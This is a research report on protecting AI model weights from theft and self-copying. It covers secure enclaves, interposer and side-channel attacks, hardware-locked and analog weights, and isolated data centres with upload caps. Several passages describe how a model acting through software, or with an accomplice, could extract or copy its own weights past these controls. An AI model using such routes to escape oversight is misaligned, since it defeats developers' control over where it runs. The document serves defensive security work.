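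It is less clear whether the GPU's own memory is encrypted. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the H100's memory is not and that Blackwell's B100 fixes this, but Nvidia's white paper confirms only the NVLink encryption. Reading this memory directly would be difficult even without encryption, because it sits in the same package as the processor. Gu and colleagues expect that trying to open the package would probably ruin the chip.

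Gu and colleagues also tested what a hostile host could learn from an H100 in protected mode. The contents of the commands between the CPU and GPU were encrypted, but most of the information attached to them was not. A host could follow the commands' progress and might be able to repeat, reorder or drop some of them. How long transfers took also revealed something about their size. None of this exposed any weights, but the researchers could not assess the path that ordinary GPU programs use, because Nvidia keeps that software closed. This secrecy would be a problem for an international rule like the one Gomes proposes, since governments would have to trust chips they could not inspect.

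Models that run across several servers also send data over a network, and that data needs protection too. Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave connections between AI chips out of their design. Vera Rubin partly avoids the problem by protecting a whole rack as one system, and many models are small enough to run on a single rack.

### The cost in speed

The protection used to have a reputation for being slow. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026), who work for the company Confidential.ai, measured the slowdown by running the same server of eight B200 GPUs with the protection on and off. The rows below use different models, so they are only roughly comparable.

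| Task | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| Answering queries on one GPU, with patched software | Under 1% |
| Answering queries on four GPUs | About 1.5% |
| Answering queries on eight GPUs | About 3% |
| Answering queries on one GPU, with standard software | 34% to 39% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10% to 13% |

Much of the avoidable slowdown comes from how the CPU sends work to the GPU. It may send many small jobs to produce each token, and the protection adds a little over 12 microseconds to each job. In one test with about 185 jobs per step, this added 2.3 milliseconds to a step that otherwise took 4.5. Bundling the jobs removes most of this delay. The standard software also makes the GPU wait while results return to the CPU, and the patches prevent this wait. Most of the remaining slowdown comes from encrypting traffic between GPUs.

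In Nvidia's own tests on the B300, tokens per second fell by 1.0% to 7.5%, according to *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*.

Loading a model slows down more. In one of Asad and Grunseid's tests, data moved from the CPU to a GPU at 3.5 gigabytes per second with protection and 51.6 without it. At those speeds, the 119 gigabytes of Qwen3.5-122B would take 34 seconds to load instead of about two. The delay hardly matters for a model that stays in place for weeks, but under a single-instance rule it would lengthen every move.

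An overhead of a few per cent is small for protecting weights that are so expensive to train, and companies have another reason to accept it, because the same enclaves keep users' conversations private. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch such services by mid-2027 at about 70%. A thief would then have to break the protection around users' data to get the weights.

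### Three attacks on server memory

In autumn 2025, two academic groups published three physical attacks on CPU enclaves. All three use an interposer, a small circuit that sits between a server's memory and its motherboard. The affected products include AMD's SEV-SNP, which protects whole virtual machines, as Intel's TDX does.

The details of Battering RAM below come from KU Leuven, the Belgian university that led the work, and The Hacker News (2025). The WireTap details come from SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* and SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) describe their own attack in *TEE.fail*.

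| | Battering RAM | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products affected | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| Type of memory | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5, the newer standard |
| Access needed | Physical | Physical | Physical, plus control of the operating system |
| Cost of equipment | About $50 | Under $1,000 | Under $1,000 |
| What the researchers obtained | Protected data, and the ability to corrupt or replay encrypted memory | An attestation key, within 45 minutes | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from inside an AMD virtual machine |
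| Reply from Intel | Out of scope | Out of scope | Out of scope |
| Reply from AMD | Little concern, as the attack is physical | Not affected | Out of scope, no fix planned |

"Out of scope" means that the companies never promised to stop this kind of attack. Intel's 2025 security announcement, *TEE.fail*, repeats its position on the two earlier attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) does the same for SEV-SNP. Their position makes sense for a hospital that rents servers from a reputable cloud company, which can keep strangers away from the machines. It does not help when the person running the machine is the suspect, and the designers of a copying limit may have to assume that.

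Nvidia's position is harder to reconcile with the results. In its white paper, Nvidia's goals include ensuring that interposers on memory and on the link to the GPU "cannot leak data or code", and the only physical attacks it excludes are "sophisticated" ones. Equipment for this kind of attack was once reported to cost about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts for less than $1,000 and think hobbyists could do the same.

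A software update can't fix the underlying weakness. When Intel moved SGX from personal computers to servers, it switched to a simpler form of memory encryption, which let the protected memory grow from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. Large models need that much memory. Intel has indicated that it can't change the encryption on existing processors, so Chuang and colleagues expect interposers to remain a threat for the foreseeable future.

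TEE.fail got around Nvidia's protection through the CPU, without reading the GPU's memory. The researchers forged the CPU's attestation and presented a GPU attestation from a different computer as their own. They could then run GPU programs, including the software behind a chatbot, without protection and still pass Nvidia's checks.

### What a stolen attestation key does to a copying limit

An intruder who breaks into one enclave gets the secrets in that enclave. A stolen attestation key is worse because it can be used on other machines. Suppose a developer's key service sends the decryption key for the weights to any machine with a valid attestation. Someone who has extracted an attestation key from their own server can use it to make an ordinary computer pass as a genuine enclave running the approved program. Because the signature is valid, the service sends the decryption key, and the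 computer's owner can decrypt the weights and copy them without limit.

This person never has to go near the machine that runs the model, so guards at the developer's data centre don't prevent the attack. A register of valid instances can't detect the fake enclave either, and would still show a single instance after the model moved there.

The Secret Network, a blockchain that runs private programs inside SGX, shares one master key among all its machines. Chuang and colleagues extracted a private key from one machine's enclave and used it to obtain the master key, which exposed the private data of the whole network. They did not need an attestation key. A company with 5,000 approved instances of a model has a similar weakness, because each instance holds the complete weights and a thief needs to break into only one. Under a strict single-instance rule, the company would have only one machine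 to defend.

Some services that rely on enclaves responded to TEE.fail by checking where a machine is, so that only hardware in a trusted data centre can receive secrets. A stricter defence is to accept only processors on an approved list, so that a key stolen from an unlisted second-hand server is useless. This would suit a single-instance rule, since the developer has to know which machine holds the model anyway. But it can't stop a technician with access to a listed machine, or a government that controls the building. Revoking a stolen key works only after someone notices the theft, and it doesn't bring back weights that have already leaked.

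A model acting only through software could not carry out any of the three attacks, because someone has to install the interposer. But it might be able to help with TEE.fail, which also needs control of the operating system, since a model with good hacking skills could provide that control. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) says the attack takes three minutes, so an accomplice in the data centre would need little time alone with the server.

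### Attacks that need only software

A few attacks have recovered weights without touching the hardware. *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (Spielman, Oswald and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker with full control of the operating system. The attack inferred weights from side effects of the computation, without reading the enclave's memory. On a small neural network with 11 inputs running in SGX, it recovered every weight in the first layer and some in deeper layers. About 20 queries per weight brought the average error below 1%.

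Stealing a large language model this way would be much harder. Even if the method worked equally well on every layer, 20 queries for each of Qwen3.5-122B's 122 billion weights would come to 2.4 trillion queries, which would take about 77 years at a thousand a second. The attack is already a serious problem for small models in CPU enclaves. It may become one for large models too, because later attacks may be more efficient and language models use some of the same kinds of mathematical function.

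Spielman's attack is one of several. A timeline by the security blog Unmitigated Risk lists CacheWarp, a software attack on SEV-SNP from 2023, and two attacks on TDX from 2024. Another from 2024, HyperTheft, also extracted model weights. The chip makers can often fix software flaws with updates, but they can't fix the interposer attacks that way. An update protects only the machines that install it, though, and a model good at finding such flaws might discover one before the chip makers do.

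In 2026, researchers showed that a program running on a GPU could take over the whole computer. They used Rowhammer, a technique in which rapid, repeated access to one part of a memory chip changes data in neighbouring parts. *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (Schneier, 2026) describes two such attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge, on consumer and workstation GPUs. A third attack, GPUBreach, from the University of Toronto, worked even with a standard defence switched on. CyberInsider reports that the Toronto team told Nvidia about GPUBreach in November 2025. Nvidia said it might update its existing advice on Rowhammer.

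None of these attacks targeted Nvidia's protected mode, and an enclave is supposed to protect its secrets even on a computer an attacker controls. The attacks matter because they could give a model control of the computer, which is where attacks like Spielman's start.

Another weakness affects GPUs that several customers share. *PAGE404* (2026) found leaks between partitions of Nvidia's Grace Hopper chip, which combines a CPU and a GPU. The paper's reviewers noted that it had not recovered a language model's inputs or outputs. A developer can also give a valuable model its own GPUs instead of sharing them.

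### Getting the weights without breaking the enclave

An enclave protects the weights from everything outside it, but the program inside can read them, and people outside choose that program. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want independent parties to check that the program uses the weights only to run the model. An agent's harness would have to stay outside the enclave, because it runs whatever commands the model gives it, and inside the enclave one of those commands could read the weights.

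Bugs in the approved program are also a risk. If it mishandles the data it receives, an attacker may be able to run other code inside the enclave. Such bugs are harder to rule out in Nvidia's system because it protects an entire virtual machine, including an operating system that is too large to check by hand, unlike Alder's code for moving enclaves.

An attacker could also alter the program before the developer approves it. Attestation would not catch this, because it only confirms that the enclave is running the approved program. This is a particular concern if the model helps write the developer's code. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that several parties build the program separately from the same source code and compare the results. A difference would reveal tampering during the build, but reviewers would still have to find anything hidden in the source code.

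After fixing a flaw in the program, the developer must also set the key service to reject the earlier version. Otherwise an attacker can start that version, pass attestation and use the known flaw to reach the weights.

The key service may be an easier target than any of these. A model using an administrator's account might change the access rules, just as a human intruder could. For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline and connecting it only when the weights need decrypting. That would work well for a single instance that rarely moves, but a provider that replaces 50 broken machines a day would need the service about every half hour and would be tempted to leave it connected.

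## Weights that work on only one chip

An enclave protects weights only while they stay inside it. Leaked weights can run on any suitable machine, so some researchers have tried to make weights that work on only one chip. They either scramble an ordinary model file with a key that only that chip can produce, or store the weights as physical properties of the chip.

### Locking a digital file

Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues (2024) tested locks of two strengths in *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware*. A soft lock makes a model slower or less accurate on the wrong chip, and a hard lock makes it useless there.

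Soft locks exploit differences in what chips do efficiently. Developers often shrink a model by setting some weights to zero (pruning) or by storing them with fewer digits (quantisation), and some chips gain much more speed from this than others. The lock is a round of extra training that keeps the model accurate in an approved form and ruins it in a form that would suit other chips. The training makes this total as small as possible:

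L(approved form) + λ × (ε − L(other form))²

Here L is the model's error score, ε is the error the designers want in the other form, and λ sets how much the second part counts. Clifford and colleagues used ε = 5 and λ = 1. A model with an error of 0.2 in both forms scores 0.2 + 4.8² = 23.24. A model with an error of 0.2 in the approved form and 5 in the other scores 0.2, so training pushes the model toward the second result.

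In one test, an image classifier kept its 93% accuracy in the approved form but fell to 10%, the level of random guessing, after unapproved pruning. The method could not distinguish between two number formats of equal precision and damaged the model in both.

A thief with the wrong chip can still imitate the approved form in software, which roughly halved the speed of a language model with 2.7 billion parameters. Retraining also removed some of the locks, in one case after about five passes through the data. In some set-ups, a change to the weights that needed much less compute recovered much of the accuracy. A soft lock might deter a competitor who would have to pay twice as much for every query, but it does little against a model that is trying to replicate, because a copy running at half speed is still usable.

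### Keys from a chip's own irregularities

A hard lock encrypts the weights with a key that the approved chip works out from its own measurable quirks. Clifford and colleagues call such a measurement a fingerprint and consider three kinds:

| Fingerprint | What the chip measures | What it identifies | Length in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | Clock cycles needed for a series of additions | A chip design | At most 20 |
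| Rounding | Tiny errors in a series of calculations | A chip model and software version | Unknown |
| Memory | The pattern in its memory at power-on | One individual chip, if the designers choose | More than 256 |

The memory fingerprint is a physically unclonable function (PUF), which turns accidental differences between chips into a number. It uses SRAM, the fast memory inside a processor. When the power comes on, each cell settles at 0 or 1 before any program writes to it. The two halves of a cell are never identical, so most cells settle the same way every time, and the pattern differs from chip to chip. Clifford and colleagues estimate an error rate of about 5%, and the chip has to correct these errors to get the same key at every start.

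A factory can't make a second chip with the same pattern, because nobody controls these differences. The key is easier to copy than the chip, because it is an ordinary number that anyone who manages to read it can copy. Some other PUFs give a different response to each query, but *IMCE*, by Shao, Fu and colleagues, notes that several of these designs are vulnerable to machine learning.

Clifford and colleagues tested the encryption on a small image classifier, which kept its full accuracy of 95.4% with the correct fingerprint but did no better than chance with any other. In one version, decrypting with a wrong fingerprint produces numbers that look like normal weights, so someone trying out fingerprints has to run the model each time to see whether it works. This raised the processor time per attempt from 0.3 to 1.3 seconds, and the increase would be much larger for a large model.

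A 20-bit fingerprint has about a million possible values. Trying them all at 1.3 seconds each would take 16 days on one processor, or less than half an hour on a thousand. Anyone who owns a chip of the same design wouldn't need to guess. A 256-bit memory fingerprint is too long to guess, but Clifford and colleagues note in a 2025 poster that using it requires firmware support that is still missing.

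All of these locks protect against a thief who has the locked file but not the approved chip. A model that copies itself, however, starts on the approved chip, which decrypts the weights into memory to run it. If the model can read that memory, the lock makes no difference. Clifford and colleagues write that none of their mechanisms provides security by itself.

The locks also don't ensure that moving the weights leaves only one usable copy. The owner could encrypt the weights again for a new chip, but the old file would still work on the old chip. Locks could also fail for an honest owner, because a driver update or an ageing chip could change the fingerprint and make the model unusable. Clifford and colleagues suggest letting locks tolerate small changes in the fingerprint.

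### A licence for one device

*Separating Intelligence from Inference* (Vinjam and Narukulla, 2025) proposes a device-bound licence for companies that sell models to run on customers' own computers. As with enclaves, the company's server releases the key to the weights only after attestation. The licence contains that key, encrypted so that only the customer's device can decrypt it. The device never saves the decrypted weights to disk.

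Someone who copies the encrypted file and the licence to another computer can't decrypt the weights there. Vinjam and Narukulla believe this use of secure hardware is new, although the FlexHEG memo of August 2024 had already listed the idea of weights that only specific chips could use. Vinjam and Narukulla don't report testing their version.

The weights are most vulnerable after decryption. One proposed machine is an office workstation with a small security chip and ordinary graphics cards. The security chip can hold the key but is far too small to run a language model, so the decrypted weights end up in the graphics cards' memory, on a computer the customer controls.

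The company would know how many licences it had issued, but not how many copies were running. The licence as described also has no expiry date, unlike the off-switch licences that Petrie proposes for chips. Vinjam and Narukulla hope models will run on a billion devices, so they have no reason to keep the number of copies low.

### Multiplying with voltages and currents

Digital locks have the same weakness as enclaves, which is that the weights become ordinary data again whenever the model runs. Analog in-memory computing might avoid this because the weights remain physical quantities during the calculation.

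A digital chip stores weights as bits and moves them from memory to a processor, which can take more time and energy than the arithmetic. An analog in-memory chip leaves the weights in place and stores each one as the conductance of a tiny device, meaning how easily current flows through it. In phase-change memory, one common type, heat switches a material between a disordered state that conducts poorly and a crystalline state that conducts well, according to *Toward Software-Equivalent Accuracy on Transformer-Based Deep Neural Networks With Analog Memory Devices*. Mixtures of the two states give values in between. IBM Research, one of the main developers of these chips, says the memory keeps the weights when the power is off.

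By Ohm's law, the current through a device equals the voltage across it multiplied by its conductance. By Kirchhoff's current law, currents that flow into the same wire add up. A neural network's computation consists mostly of multiplying inputs by weights and adding the results, so a grid of such devices can perform most of that computation.

Suppose a grid has two horizontal wires and two vertical ones, with a device at each crossing. The inputs are voltages on the horizontal wires, and the outputs are the currents leaving through the vertical wires. The numbers in this example are invented.

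| | Column A | Column B |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1, input 0.1 volts | 10 microsiemens, so 1 microamp | 30 microsiemens, so 3 microamps |
| Row 2, input 0.2 volts | 20 microsiemens, so 4 microamps | 5 microsiemens, so 1 microamp |
| Output | 5 microamps | 4 microamps |

The grid has done four multiplications and two additions in one step. Since a conductance can't be negative, chips often store each weight as the difference between two devices' conductances. For example, conductances of 10 and 25 give a weight of −15. Converters at the edges turn digital inputs into electrical signals and the output currents back into digital numbers.

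*Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* (Karfakis and Gupta, 2026) simulates 512-by-512 grids. A large layer of a model needs many such grids, and some steps remain digital, such as the attention calculation, which relates the words of a text to each other. The paper cites projections that these chips would be 40 to 140 times as energy-efficient as an Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, for models that fit on them. Companies are developing the chips to save energy, and any protection against copying would be a side effect.

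### Noise, drift and uneven devices

Analog devices are imprecise in several ways:

- Programming noise: a device that should have a conductance of 20 may end up at 19.4.
- Read noise: the same device gives a slightly different current each time.
- Drift: the conductance changes over hours and days, usually downwards in phase-change memory.
- Variation: the same electrical pulse changes one device more than another, so every chip has its own pattern of errors.

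In the example above, suppose the devices in column A end up at 10.3 and 19.4, and those in column B at 29.1 and 5.2. The outputs are then 4.91 and 3.95 instead of 5 and 4. If every conductance then drifts down by 5%, the outputs fall to 4.66 and 3.75. The chip can correct a uniform drift by multiplying every output by the same number, but this doesn't remove errors that differ from device to device.

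In a large model, millions of these small errors add up. In Karfakis and Gupta's simulation, the 14-billion-parameter language model Phi-4 averaged 74.4% on four standard tests when run digitally. One day after it was programmed onto simulated analog chips, it averaged 27.0%, close to the score expected from guessing.

### Language models on analog chips

*Demonstration of transformer-based ALBERT model on a 14nm analog AI inference chip* describes how an IBM team ran ALBERT, a compact language model that classifies text, on a real analog chip, storing its 7.1 million weights in 28.3 million phase-change devices. Accuracy was on average 1.8% below that of the digital version. Drift lowered accuracy by about 5% over 30 days, but recalibration reduced this loss to less than 1%. *An analog-AI chip for energy-efficient speech recognition and transcription* reports that an earlier IBM system ran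 a larger speech-recognition model, with 45 million weights spread over five chips.

These models are tiny by current standards. At the same number of weights per chip as ALBERT, Qwen3.5-122B would need about 17,000 chips.

Work on larger models has mostly focused on making them tolerate the errors. Büchel, Chalas and colleagues (2025), in *Analog Foundation Models*, retrained two open-weight models, Phi-3-mini and Llama-3.2-1B, for noisy analog hardware. They added artificial errors to the calculations during training so that the models would learn to cope with them. The retrained models performed about as well as digital models that store each weight in 4 bits. But the method takes a lot of computation because it requires training on billions of tokens.

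Karfakis and Gupta, of the University of California, Los Angeles, avoid the retraining by rewriting each layer's calculation in an equivalent form that suits the chip better. The range of conductances has to cover the largest weight, so a few very large weights squeeze all the others into a small part of that range, where errors matter more. The method mixes the weights to even them out. For example, it could turn weights of 8 and 0 into 5.7 and 5.7, and a digital step after the calculation would reverse the mixing.

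With this method, Phi-4's average score on the simulated chips rose from 27.0% to 72.2%, within about two points of the digital original. Smaller models recovered less. Karfakis and Gupta also compared their results with those of the IBM models, using IBM's noise level:

| Average score on simulated analog hardware | Phi-3-mini | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 72.9% | 36.4% |
| Retrained by Büchel and colleagues | 79.7% | 45.5% |
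| Rewritten by Karfakis and Gupta, without retraining | 78.4% | 42.8% |

Nobody has yet built an analog chip that holds a leading language model. The review *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (2026) lists as an open question which parts of a language model suit analog hardware. Some designs use SRAM, which is more precise but takes up more space. *IMC-CLINIC* (2026) notes that modern language models don't fit on these chips, so the chips have to keep loading the weights from ordinary memory, where someone could copy them like any other file.

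### Knowledge that dies with the hardware

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, thinks analog computing could go much further. In 2022 he coined the term "mortal computation" for learning that depends so closely on one piece of hardware that the result is useless on any other. If the hardware fails, the knowledge is lost. *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024) recounts that Hinton contrasted this with ordinary software, which is immortal because the same weights can run on another machine. *Mortal Computation* (2023) compares the loss to an organism's habits and knowledge disappearing when it dies.

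Hinton (2023), in the talk abstract *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, explains the attraction of weights that work on only one chip. Digital computers need precise manufacturing and a lot of energy so that every machine gives the same result. A computer that learns could instead use cheap, irregular, low-power parts and learn to work with their peculiarities. The designers would not have to know what these were, but they would need a learning method that worked without that knowledge.

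A model of this kind would satisfy a single-instance rule without a register or a secret key. There would be no file to send, so the model could move only if someone carried the hardware.

Hinton was not proposing a safeguard, and he thinks digital computers will probably win out over mortal ones. Thousands of copies of a digital model can each learn from different data and then share what they learned by averaging the changes to their weights. Mortal computers would have to learn from each other's outputs, a form of distillation that Hinton calls "a slow and painful process". He also points out that backpropagation, the standard way of training neural networks, scales much better than any method yet found for analog hardware.

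### Most analog weights can be copied

Today's analog chips are far from mortal computation, because their weights begin as a digital file. According to *Update Disturbance‐Resilient Analog ReRAM Crossbar Arrays for In‐Memory Deep Learning Accelerators*, chips designed to run models don't support training, so developers train on digital processors. Training a leading model costs more than $100 million, according to the same paper.

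IBM's engineers trained ALBERT digitally and then programmed the resulting weights into the chip. They could program many more chips from the same file, and every copy would work despite slightly different errors. Büchel and colleagues found that their analog models could also run on low-precision digital hardware. Karfakis and Gupta's method makes copying even easier because it starts from weights that anyone can download and needs no training for the new chip.

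A developer could delete the digital file after programming the chip, but the chip would still hold the weights. Researchers who study the security of these chips assume that a determined attacker can read those weights. *Survey of Security Issues in Memristor-based Machine Learning Accelerators for RF Analysis* (2023) warns that someone with physical access might steal an entire model by probing individual cells or by using the chip's own circuits. (Memristors are devices whose conductance depends on the currents that have passed through them.) The chip keeps the weights without power, so a thief could take it away and work on it elsewhere.

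Reading the cells introduces errors, but these may not offer much protection. Suppose programming a weight and reading it each add an independent error of 3%. A thief who reads a weight from the chip then gets a value that is off by about √(3² + 3²) = 4.2%, and programming that value into a second chip raises the error to about 5.2%. The error stays at about 5.2% for every further copy, because the first reading produces a digital file from which the thief can program any number of chips.

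A model that works on an analog chip already tolerates errors of roughly this kind. *Fully on-chip MAC at 14nm enabled by accurate row-wise programming* gives a weight error of just under 3% for an IBM test chip. In Karfakis and Gupta's simulations, the weights had an effective precision of about 4 bits, or 16 distinguishable levels, one day after programming. Making a model robust enough for analog hardware probably also makes it robust to imperfect copying. No one has tested this with a large language model, since none yet runs on such a chip.

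Several groups have proposed ways to protect the stored weights:

- Rahman and Burleson (2025), in *Integrated Security Mechanisms for Weight Protection in Memristive Crossbar Arrays*, use a secret key to rearrange data in the chip, and add marks that help an owner prove that a leaked model was theirs.
- *Physical unclonable in-memory computing for simultaneous protecting private data* (2025) describes a coding scheme based on a PUF on the chip, which also hides the structure of the network.
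- *Efficient and Encrypted Inference using Binarized Neural Networks within In-Memory Computing Architectures* (2025) uses a key from a PUF to transform the weights before storing them. The chip calculates with the transformed weights directly. Without the key, accuracy falls below 15%.

The method for binarized networks, whose weights have only two possible values, comes closest to fixing the weakness of digital locks, because the chip never has to restore the original weights. But the networks it protects are very simple. All three methods also depend on something secret, so the analog storage itself doesn't make the weights hard to copy.

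### A layer that no other chip has

Park, Koo and colleagues (2026), in *Model‐Inversion‐Resistant Physical Unclonable Neural Network Using Vertical NAND Flash Memory*, make the chip's irregularities part of the model. They use commercial flash memory, the kind found in phones and solid-state drives. A weak electrical pulse erases some cells but not others, depending on tiny manufacturing differences. The resulting random pattern is different on every chip and reappears each time the chip repeats the pulse.

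The pattern serves as one layer of a small neural network. Training never changes it, so the other layers learn to work with it. When the network is not in use, the chip hides the pattern by overwriting every cell in that layer with the same value.

Park and colleagues tested how well the network sorted heartbeat recordings into five types. It was right about 80% of the time with its own random layer. When they copied all the other layers to a different chip, accuracy fell to about 20%, the same as random guessing would give if the five types were equally common.

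This is the clearest demonstration so far of a network that fails when someone copies its weights to another chip, but it has several limits:

- Park and colleagues measured real memory cells but simulated the network in software.
- Only one layer is unique. All the other weights are ordinary values that anyone with access could copy.
- The position of the unique layer matters. When it was deeper in the network, the layers before it had already done much of the work, and the copy lost less accuracy.
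- The copied layers stayed exactly as they were. The result doesn't rule out that someone could retrain them to work with the new chip's random layer.

The last limit is important for a large model. If a thief could adapt a copied model with a small amount of retraining, the unique layer would make each copy take more work but would not prevent copying.

The network learned through the forward-forward algorithm, which Hinton introduced in 2022. The algorithm needs no backward pass, so it works on hardware whose behavior isn't fully known. But it reaches only about 60% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, compared with 80% to 90% for backpropagation. Park and colleagues also trained versions with backpropagation. The weights of these versions worked just as badly when copied to other chips, but backpropagation would require a different memory layout.

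### Learning on the chip

For analog weights to exist in only one place, the model would have to be trained on the chip, with no digital master copy. The finished weights would also have to be impossible to read accurately enough to use elsewhere.

Small systems have met the first condition. *Hafnium-Based Ferroelectric Post-Moore Electronics*, a 2026 review, describes a memristor chip that learned to recognise handwritten digits. Training on the chip raised its accuracy on new images from 8.4%, slightly worse than guessing, to 92.3%. *Implementation of offset corrected AGAD algorithm on 130-nm CMOS technology–based RRAM array* (Lee, Solomon and colleagues, September 2026) reports the first use on real hardware of an advanced method for analog training. The researchers used it to transfer a set of weights within a memory array, not to train a language model.

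Training is harder than running a finished model because it has to adjust the weights repeatedly. Kang, Won and colleagues (2025) explain in *Disturbance‐Aware On‐Chip Training with Mitigation Schemes for Massively Parallel Computing* that when a chip updates many cells at once, some change more than they should, and the updates can disturb neighbouring cells.

| System | Where the model learned | Could someone copy a digital master? | What it did |
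|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT on IBM's chip | Digital computers | Yes | Classified text, with 7.1 million weights |
| Phi-4 in Karfakis and Gupta's simulation | Digital computers | Yes | Answered test questions, with 14 billion parameters |
| Park and colleagues' flash network | A simulation based on real memory cells | Yes, except for one layer | Classified heartbeats and handwritten digits |
| The memristor chip | On the chip | Training on the chip doesn't require one | Recognised handwritten digits |

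The condition about reading is the hardest to meet. A chip has to sense the currents from its cells to calculate anything, and the same circuits can reveal the weights. Mortal computation in Hinton's sense would need the model to depend on physical quirks of its chip that such measurements miss. These experiments don't show that this is possible for a model anywhere near the size of a language model.

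### Backups, updates and inspection

If someone did build such a model, losing the chip would mean losing the model. A fire or a power surge could destroy a model that cost $100 million to train. A large model would also need many chips. Suppose, for illustration, that it used 100 and each had a 2% chance of failing in a given year. The chance that none failed that year would be about 13%. The developer could replace a broken chip, but would have to train the new one to work with the others.

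Drift would be a constant problem, because without a digital master the operator would have no record of the correct values to use in reprogramming the chip. Recalibration like IBM's can compensate for some of the drift, and further training might repair more, but the model might not end up quite the same as before.

Updates would be slow even with a master, because reprogramming analog devices takes a lot of time and energy, as *Efficient transformer adaptation for analog in-memory computing via low-rank adapters* (2024) points out. Its method trains a small set of additional weights instead. Li, Wu and Chen (2026), in *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware*, apply a similar approach to Llama models with up to 8 billion parameters, leaving the original weights fixed on the chip. This could work for one instance of a mortal model. But a provider with 5,000 instances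 couldn't train the additional weights once and send them to every chip, because each instance would have learned differently. If the developer discovered a dangerous flaw, it would have to correct the instances one by one.

A mortal model would also be harder to inspect. Developers can test a copy of an ordinary model, restore the copy after each test and give the same file to outside evaluators. With a mortal model, they would have to test the model itself and couldn't undo any changes a test made. Inspectors also couldn't check the weights against an approved version, as attestation allows for a digital file. Researchers who study how models work internally would need some way to read the weights, and an intruder could use the same access to copy them.

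## Data centres built so that weights cannot leave

Another approach is to let a developer copy its weights freely inside a guarded site but stop the weights from leaving. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026) describes what such a site would need. It is a first draft written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that wants AI companies to have the option of resisting the world's best state hackers by 2028 or 2029. The draft considers an attacker equivalent to about 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. It covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips.

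### RAND's five security levels

SL5 (security level 5) is the top of a scale from RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. RAND interviewed 32 experts and defined each level by the attackers a system should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of measures for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Encryption and basic access control |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights only on servers, and monitoring of copies |
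| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Access only through software that makes copying harder |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on the rate of output |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. The experts largely agreed about the lower levels but not the higher ones. Some thought SL3 would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

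From SL2 upwards, RAND recommends keeping all copies of the weights on a small number of monitored systems. This restricts where copies can be kept, but not how many there are.

### Weight Enclaves

The central part of the standard is the Weight Enclave, an isolated network inside a single building. (It is much larger than a secure enclave, which is part of a processor.) The Weight Enclave contains every system that has to read the weights, including those that train the model, run it or study its internal workings. A wider network for the company's other research surrounds the enclave. This network can extend to other buildings but has no connection to the outside world. To reach the internet, the weights would have to leave the Weight Enclave and then the wider network.

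Inside a Weight Enclave, computers run only software that the developer has tested and signed, so nobody can write code there and run it on the spot. AI agents can still run their own experiments, but only in confined environments on the wider network. The model therefore computes its replies inside the enclave, while any commands in them run outside it. In Palisade's experiment, by contrast, the agent could run commands on the machine that held the weights.

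Signed software can still leak data if an intruder who controls the host computer runs approved operations in a harmful order. Thiergart and colleagues note that current AI chips have no mechanism to prevent this.

The building rules come from US standards for rooms that hold secret intelligence. They ban wireless devices, require shielding against stray radio signals and, with few exceptions, rule out windows. At least two people with the highest clearance must be present at all times.

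A network without outside connections can't serve customers over the internet. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a company close to automating AI research, which may get more value from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. If the company also sold access to that model, it would need another copy of the weights on servers connected to the internet, and a thief would presumably target that copy instead. RAND did not require full isolation for models serving customers, and called for more research on how to protect them at SL5.

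### How long a file takes to leave

A Weight Enclave still has to send out the model's answers. The standard requires hardware that caps how fast data can leave, so that stealing the weights would take too long even if nobody noticed the attempt. This works because answers are much smaller than the weights. An earlier forum post, *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, made the same argument and added that such limits are relatively simple to enforce.

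Thiergart and colleagues leave each organisation to choose the cap based on the size of its model and the attackers it expects. The minimum time for a theft is the size of the file in bits divided by the cap. RAND estimated in 2024 that leading models took up terabytes. A two-terabyte file contains 16 trillion bits, so at one megabit per second it would take about 185 days to leave.

The caps below are illustrative. The last column assumes that a token of text takes up four bytes.

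| Cap per second | 119 gigabytes (Qwen3.5-122B) | 2 terabytes | Tokens that could leave per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit | 16 minutes | 4.4 hours | 31 million |
| 10 megabits | 26 hours | 19 days | 310,000 |
| 1 megabit | 11 days | 185 days | 31,000 |
| 100 kilobits | 110 days | 5.1 years | 3,100 |

A lower cap also allows less legitimate work. If each agent sends out 50 tokens a second, a cap of one megabit per second supports about 600 agents. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's reasoning before an answer leaves the enclave. If nine in ten of those tokens are reasoning, removing them lets the same cap support about 6,000 agents.

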